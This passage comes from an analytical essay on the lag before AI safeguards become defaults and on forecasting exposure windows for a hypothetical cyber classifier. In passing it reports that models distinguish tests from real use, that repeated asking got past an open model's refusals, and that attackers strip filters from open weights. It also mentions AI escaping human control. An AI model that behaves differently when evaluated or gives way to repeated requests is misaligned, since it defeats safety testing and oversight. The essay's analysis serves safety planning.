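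These findings are limited evidence about causes. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, the most common method, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees may give the reasons that sound best or the ones that persuaded their managers. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where decisions may be made differently.

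Adoption may also be slower when results are hard to check. In four of the twelve companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied, AI agents could do more in experiments than the companies used them for in production. Tests could find certain faults but couldn't establish that the work met its purpose, so people still had to check it. The study covers software development agents, but safeguards can have the same problem, since it is much easier to measure how many requests a filter blocks than how many disasters it prevents.

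Useful AI products also take time to spread. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants took one to four years to become common among developers, while medical systems that matched doctors in research often needed another three to five years. A safety technique that takes two years to reach default tools isn't necessarily being neglected.

### Hindsight and secrecy

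The person who scored the techniques in the table already knew which ones had succeeded. It is easy to decide afterwards that DPO fitted existing code well and that tamper-resistant training didn't. With seven predictors and only twelve techniques, some combination of predictors would probably fit the adoption speeds even if none of them mattered. The cases aren't independent either, because Microsoft and Anthropic each made decisions that affect several rows. A fairer test would have several people score new techniques on the day the papers appear, including the many obscure ones.

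Secrecy could distort the results in a different way, since some apparent delays are really delays in disclosure. Sometimes outsiders can't see the model at all. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, describes a model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic planned to use only internally. Any safeguard on that model would have no public product date unless Anthropic reported one.

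Companies that promise to publish risk reports disclose more than others, which could make obligations look more effective at speeding adoption than they are. The recorded lag for inoculation prompting is four months largely because Anthropic described its training in such a report. If another company had adopted the technique just as quickly without disclosing it, the public record would show it as unused there.

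## Forecasting when a mitigation will be in place

Whether a safeguard takes four months or three years to become a default, it has to be in place before the models become dangerous. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both when the safeguard will cover a particular group of models and when those models will gain the capability it is supposed to contain.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between those two dates:

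exposure window = date the mitigation covers the models − date the models gain the dangerous capability

The first date is the technique's publication date plus its adoption lag, so

E = (P + L) − C

where P is the publication date, L is the lag to the chosen milestone and C is the date the models gain the capability.

Suppose a paper comes out in January 2027 and the lag is ten months. If the models gain the capability in June 2027, the window is five months. If they gain it in February 2028, the window is −3 months, which means the mitigation is ready three months early. A negative window gives one company a useful margin for error, but it doesn't protect people attacked with another company's model.

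The window in which a problem can occur without a mitigation can be longer than the lag between the paper describing the problem and the mitigation. OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, which gave customers a way to weaken the model's safety training. By August 2024, OpenAI was testing finished models in some form. That was at most ten months after the October 2023 paper on the problem, but up to 12 months after customers could first cause it.

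The capability date is often uncertain too. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release, partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A company may also have a capable model for months before releasing it. The release date is the right one for misuse by the public, but an earlier date makes more sense for theft or misuse by staff.

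### A forecasting procedure

1. Choose the milestone and the group of models. "Will this filter be on by default for ordinary customers of company X?" has a checkable answer, and "Will the industry adopt it?" doesn't.
2. Collect the lags to that milestone in comparable cases, including cases that haven't reached it.
3. Estimate what share of such techniques reach the milestone by each month.
4. Adjust for whatever makes this technique unusual, such as its running cost, its fit with existing code or a promise to use it.
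5. Give a range of dates and a probability of "never". In practice "never" needs a cut-off, such as five years, or nobody could ever score the forecast.
6. Subtract the capability date, which has a range of its own.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong.

### Keeping the unfinished cases

The eight cases contain twelve techniques, and five of them had not become defaults when last checked. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, because the wait has a known start but no known end, as with the invented filter Lantern. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial stops while some patients are still alive. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which is simple enough to do by hand:

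S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

S(t) is the estimated share of techniques still not on by default after t months. Its formula has one bracket for each month, up to month t, in which at least one technique became a default. In each bracket, d is the number of techniques that became defaults that month, and n is the number that were not yet defaults just before that month. A technique that has not become a default counts towards n only while it is being tracked.

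The table uses RLHF's earlier date, the upper limit for LoRA, and the later of the two dates for checks on hosted fine-tuning.

| Months since the start | Techniques still waiting | Technique that became a default | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Pretraining data filtering | 92% |
| 4 | 11 | Constitutional classifiers | 83% |
| 7 | 10 | Checks on hosted fine-tuning | 75% |
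| 8 | 9 | Azure jailbreak detection | 67% |
| 11 | 8 | DPO | 58% |
| 35 | 4 | LoRA | 44% |
| 55 | 1 | RLHF | 0% |

Seven techniques had not yet reached default tools after month 11. Three of them were unfinished cases with less than 35 months of observation, which leaves four at month 35. LoRA reached default tools that month, so the share of techniques not yet in default tools falls by a quarter, from 58% to 44%.

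A forecaster who studied only the successes would get a very different answer:

| Treatment of the five unfinished cases | Default within 12 months | Default within 36 months | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as unfinished | 42% | 56% | 35 months |
| Dropped | 71% | 86% | 8 months |
| Counted as defaults on the day of the last check | 42% | 92% | About 20 months |

Dropping the unfinished cases cuts the median from almost three years to eight months. People make this mistake when they look up a few famous techniques and average their lags.

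The 35-month median depends heavily on LoRA, which isn't a safety technique. Without it, the median rises to 55 months, because RLHF becomes the only technique to reach the milestone after the first year. The final figure is 0% because RLHF was the only case left by then and happened to succeed, so it doesn't show that every technique eventually becomes a default. The 42% is also a rough estimate, since the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 70% if the twelve techniques were a random sample.

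They aren't a random sample, since most were already well known. A forecast for an obscure paper should start much closer to the roughly 2% of methods in Pan's data that reached a framework. The forecasting method also assumes that a technique that drops out of view is as likely to succeed later as one that stays in view. That is doubtful for tamper-resistant training, which outsiders keep breaking.

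The estimate also doesn't give the probability that a technique will never become a default, so the forecaster has to judge it. About 44% of the techniques had not become defaults after three years, and a few of those probably will later, as RLHF did. For a technique about as well known as these twelve, 30% to 40% seems a reasonable starting point.

### One classifier, three forecasts

Suppose a company publishes a classifier called Breakwater on 5 December 2026. The classifier blocks help with a kind of cyberattack that no model can yet carry out. The company expects its next model, due in April 2027, to be the first that can, and it has promised not to release such a model without the classifier. A rival's hosted model will gain the same ability in June.

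| Models | When they gain the capability | Chance that Breakwater is on by default by then | Median date for default | Chance of "never" within five years | Exposure window at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inventor's | April 2027 | 85% | April 2027 | 5% | 0 months |
| A rival's, hosted | June 2027 | 20% | June 2028 | 30% | 12 months |
| Open-weight | July to November 2027 | Under 5% | None | 80% | No end date |

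These percentages are judgements, though each starts from comparable cases.

The best comparisons for forecasting when the inventor will deploy a technique are techniques from a company that already had a product to put them in. Three of Anthropic's were in place within four months, but a fourth, the second generation of constitutional classifiers, still had no confirmed date for live blocking after more than ten months. That is a rate of 75%, and the promise justifies a slightly higher estimate. Since all four cases come from one company, the estimate would be lower for a company that cared less about safety.

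An 80% range for the inventor's date would run from about February to August 2027. If the model came out in April regardless, the exposure window would be between −2 and 4 months. But the company's promise ties the two dates together, so if Breakwater is late and the company keeps its word, the model is late too and the window stays at zero. Such a promise shortens the exposure window more than a faster engineering team would, as long as the company doesn't rewrite it.

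The rival has not promised to adopt Breakwater. Hosted providers turned on jailbreak detection and tests of fine-tuned models by default within eight months, but two other safeguards, Azure's detection of indirect attacks and Bedrock Guardrails, were still optional after more than 32 months. The Kaplan–Meier estimate for these four falls to 50% at month 8 and stays there. Breakwater's chances should be somewhat lower, because the rival would have to copy a competitor's method from a paper that probably leaves out some details. The forecast is therefore a 35% chance that the rival has Breakwater in place within a year and a 50% chance within 18 months. The 80% range starts in about April 2027 and has no upper end, because the chance that the rival never adopts it is well above 10%.

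A rival could also protect its model without Breakwater, as OpenAI did with its own biology filter. A forecast of when rivals will adopt Breakwater is therefore narrower than a forecast of when their models will be protected, and anyone using a forecast for policy should be clear about which they need.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The third forecast depends on how soon an open-weight model can do what the best closed model could do in April. Several groups have measured this gap in the past year.

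*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the day a model's weights become public and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a general index of ability. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi's score, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Because the gap grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, a forecaster should look at several releases. Most of the releases Raschka lists were two to six months behind at launch.

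Even the 93-day figure measures a wait that has ended. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368, compared with 337 for Kimi, and no open model had matched it. The wait for an open model to match it had not ended by that date, so it is right-censored too.

Other estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. The research group Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

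For Breakwater, cyberattack skills matter more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that a newer model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) also reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

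| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

The gap varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture. Adding three to seven months to April gives July to November 2027 for Breakwater's capability. The later half of that range is more likely because the capability is a cyber skill. The gap could also be wider for a sudden jump in capability. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large gains that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5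 made in April 2026.

Extending a trend line is a risky way to make this forecast. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the shrinking gap between open-source and frontier models on one general index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. On that date, Raschka found a three-month gap using another index from the same company. Dborin had doubted the prediction from the start and had also checked 18 benchmarks. Their average gap had been almost flat at just under five months, which turned out to be the better predictor.

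### Why the third window has no end date

The classifier could reach users of open-weight models if a common program for running them, such as vLLM, turned it on by default. This hadn't happened for open-source guardrails after about three years, so an 80% chance that it won't happen for Breakwater within five years is, if anything, too low.

A default would help only people who leave it on, because an attacker would delete it. The models' own refusals hardly slowed AISI's testers either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after they asked a few more times. It was also cheap to run, at roughly $1.19 for one long attempt at a simulated network, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

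For determined misuse of open-weight models, it is better to forecast how long everyone else has to prepare than to forecast Breakwater's date.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It starts when people can clearly see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when models that can do it are widely available. Toner argues that restricting a fixed capability forever won't work, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. Within a couple of years, something that took a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip. During the buffer, governments and companies can make the attack less harmful, for example by helping power companies improve their security or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues,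 2024) made a similar case for reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent.

According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a new capability, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the capability sooner. In the Breakwater example, defenders who first learn of the capability when the inventor's model comes out in April have three to seven months. If the inventor publishes its concerns with the paper in December, they have seven to eleven months, which is a large gain from a warning alone.

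That may still not be enough time, since replacing the software in a country's water systems takes longer than eleven months. Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, that several threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The argument also covers only misuse by people, and Toner is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

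### The dispute over pace

All three forecasts assumed that the capability arrives in April 2027. Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance and spread.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are costly. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company, looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One problem was that the tool used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input. Regulation also slows adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect both constraints to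 continue.

If hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, the harm it causes there will build up slowly, and there will be time to put safeguards in place. This argument is much weaker for misuse, because a criminal with a downloaded model doesn't need a regulator's approval or a redesigned workplace. Organisations that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to adopt protection against other people's AI, which would leave them exposed for longer.

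Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, but unevenly. Over half the population uses it in some countries, but probably under 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Giving a single adoption date would obscure these differences. Even a filter that is on everywhere can work less well in some languages, as Microsoft acknowledges about Azure's.

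The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society.

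The project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress, which is a reason to keep the range wide in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Then, within three months of its most recent forecast, the group concluded that AI was already speeding up research by an amount that had less than a 4% chance under its most aggressive model.

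For Breakwater, this disagreement matters more than any plausible error in the adoption lag. The rival provider has a median lag of 18 months. If its models gain the capability in June 2027, the window is 12 months. If progress is slower and they gain it in June 2029, the window is −12 months, even though the same people are doing the same safety work. The sceptics and the AI Futures Project could therefore agree on every lag in the eight cases and still disagree about whether safeguards will be in time.

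### Does AI speed up safety work as much?

Faster AI research wouldn't lengthen exposure windows if it shortened adoption lags equally. Lifland and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

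There is no similar figure for the adoption of safety techniques, but a simple model shows why the speed-up might be smaller. Split a lag into engineering, which AI can accelerate, and waiting for things such as customer trials, legal review and the next model release:

new lag = engineering time / speed-up + waiting time

Suppose a safeguard needs four months of engineering and eight of waiting, while a new capability needs ten months of engineering and two of waiting. Both take 12 months, so the window between them is zero. If engineering becomes 1.7 times as fast, the safeguard takes 10.4 months and the capability 7.9. The safeguard arrives sooner than before, but two and a half months after the capability. These proportions are invented, and a safeguard that needed little waiting would do much better.

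The best evidence on adoption is Pan's finding that the number of new reinforcement learning methods reaching a framework within 180 days barely changed while the number of papers multiplied. Whatever increased the number of papers, possibly including AI assistance, did not lead maintainers to accept more of them. Most of these methods were not safety methods, but safety methods need approval from the same maintainers.

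When developers fix a flaw in an open-source program, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the test was controlled and that Firefox has over 200 million users. Publishing an AI safety technique can create a similar gap, since attackers can learn from the paper what to look for at companies that haven't installed the defence.

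Wider news supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI is accelerating cyber threats. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written after a run of serious flaws came to light in October, points to a steep rise in vulnerabilities and to reports that emergency responders were strained. Lambert reads the strain as a sign of "the system working", because more people are patching things. That may well be true, but the strain also suggests that finding flaws has sped up more than fixing them.

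The constitutional classifier is the best counterexample. Language models write most of its training data, so better models should make new versions faster to build. Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's classifiers in under three weeks, but it already had the rules, the testers, the customers and the authority to change the product, so it had very little to wait for.

### Signs to watch

Some public events should move a forecast before the milestone itself arrives:

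- **A dated commitment.** This is the strongest sign, particularly if the company has promised to hold back a model until the safeguard is ready. Later versions of the policy can still move the date.
- **A cloud preview.** This is good evidence of intent and weaker evidence of an outcome, as with Google's RLHF service.
- **A merged library implementation.** This means the maintainers have accepted the code into the main version. It settles the library milestone but is weak evidence about defaults, since users may still have to choose the technique by name.
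- **A lower running cost.** A much cheaper version, like the second generation of constitutional classifiers, matters most to a provider with no promise to keep.
- **Failed attacks by outsiders.** For tamper-resistant training, this would matter more than another good result from the inventors.
- **Promised weights.** An open developer that announces a release date for a model near the frontier has given a fairly precise end date for somebody's adaptation buffer.

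A forecaster can decide in advance how much each sign should change the forecast. The rival provider discussed earlier has a 35% chance of turning Breakwater on within a year. Suppose that 80% of filters that become defaults within a year appear in preview during the first six months, compared with 20% of those that don't. A preview by the end of June would then raise the chance to about 68%, and the lack of one would lower it to about 12%.
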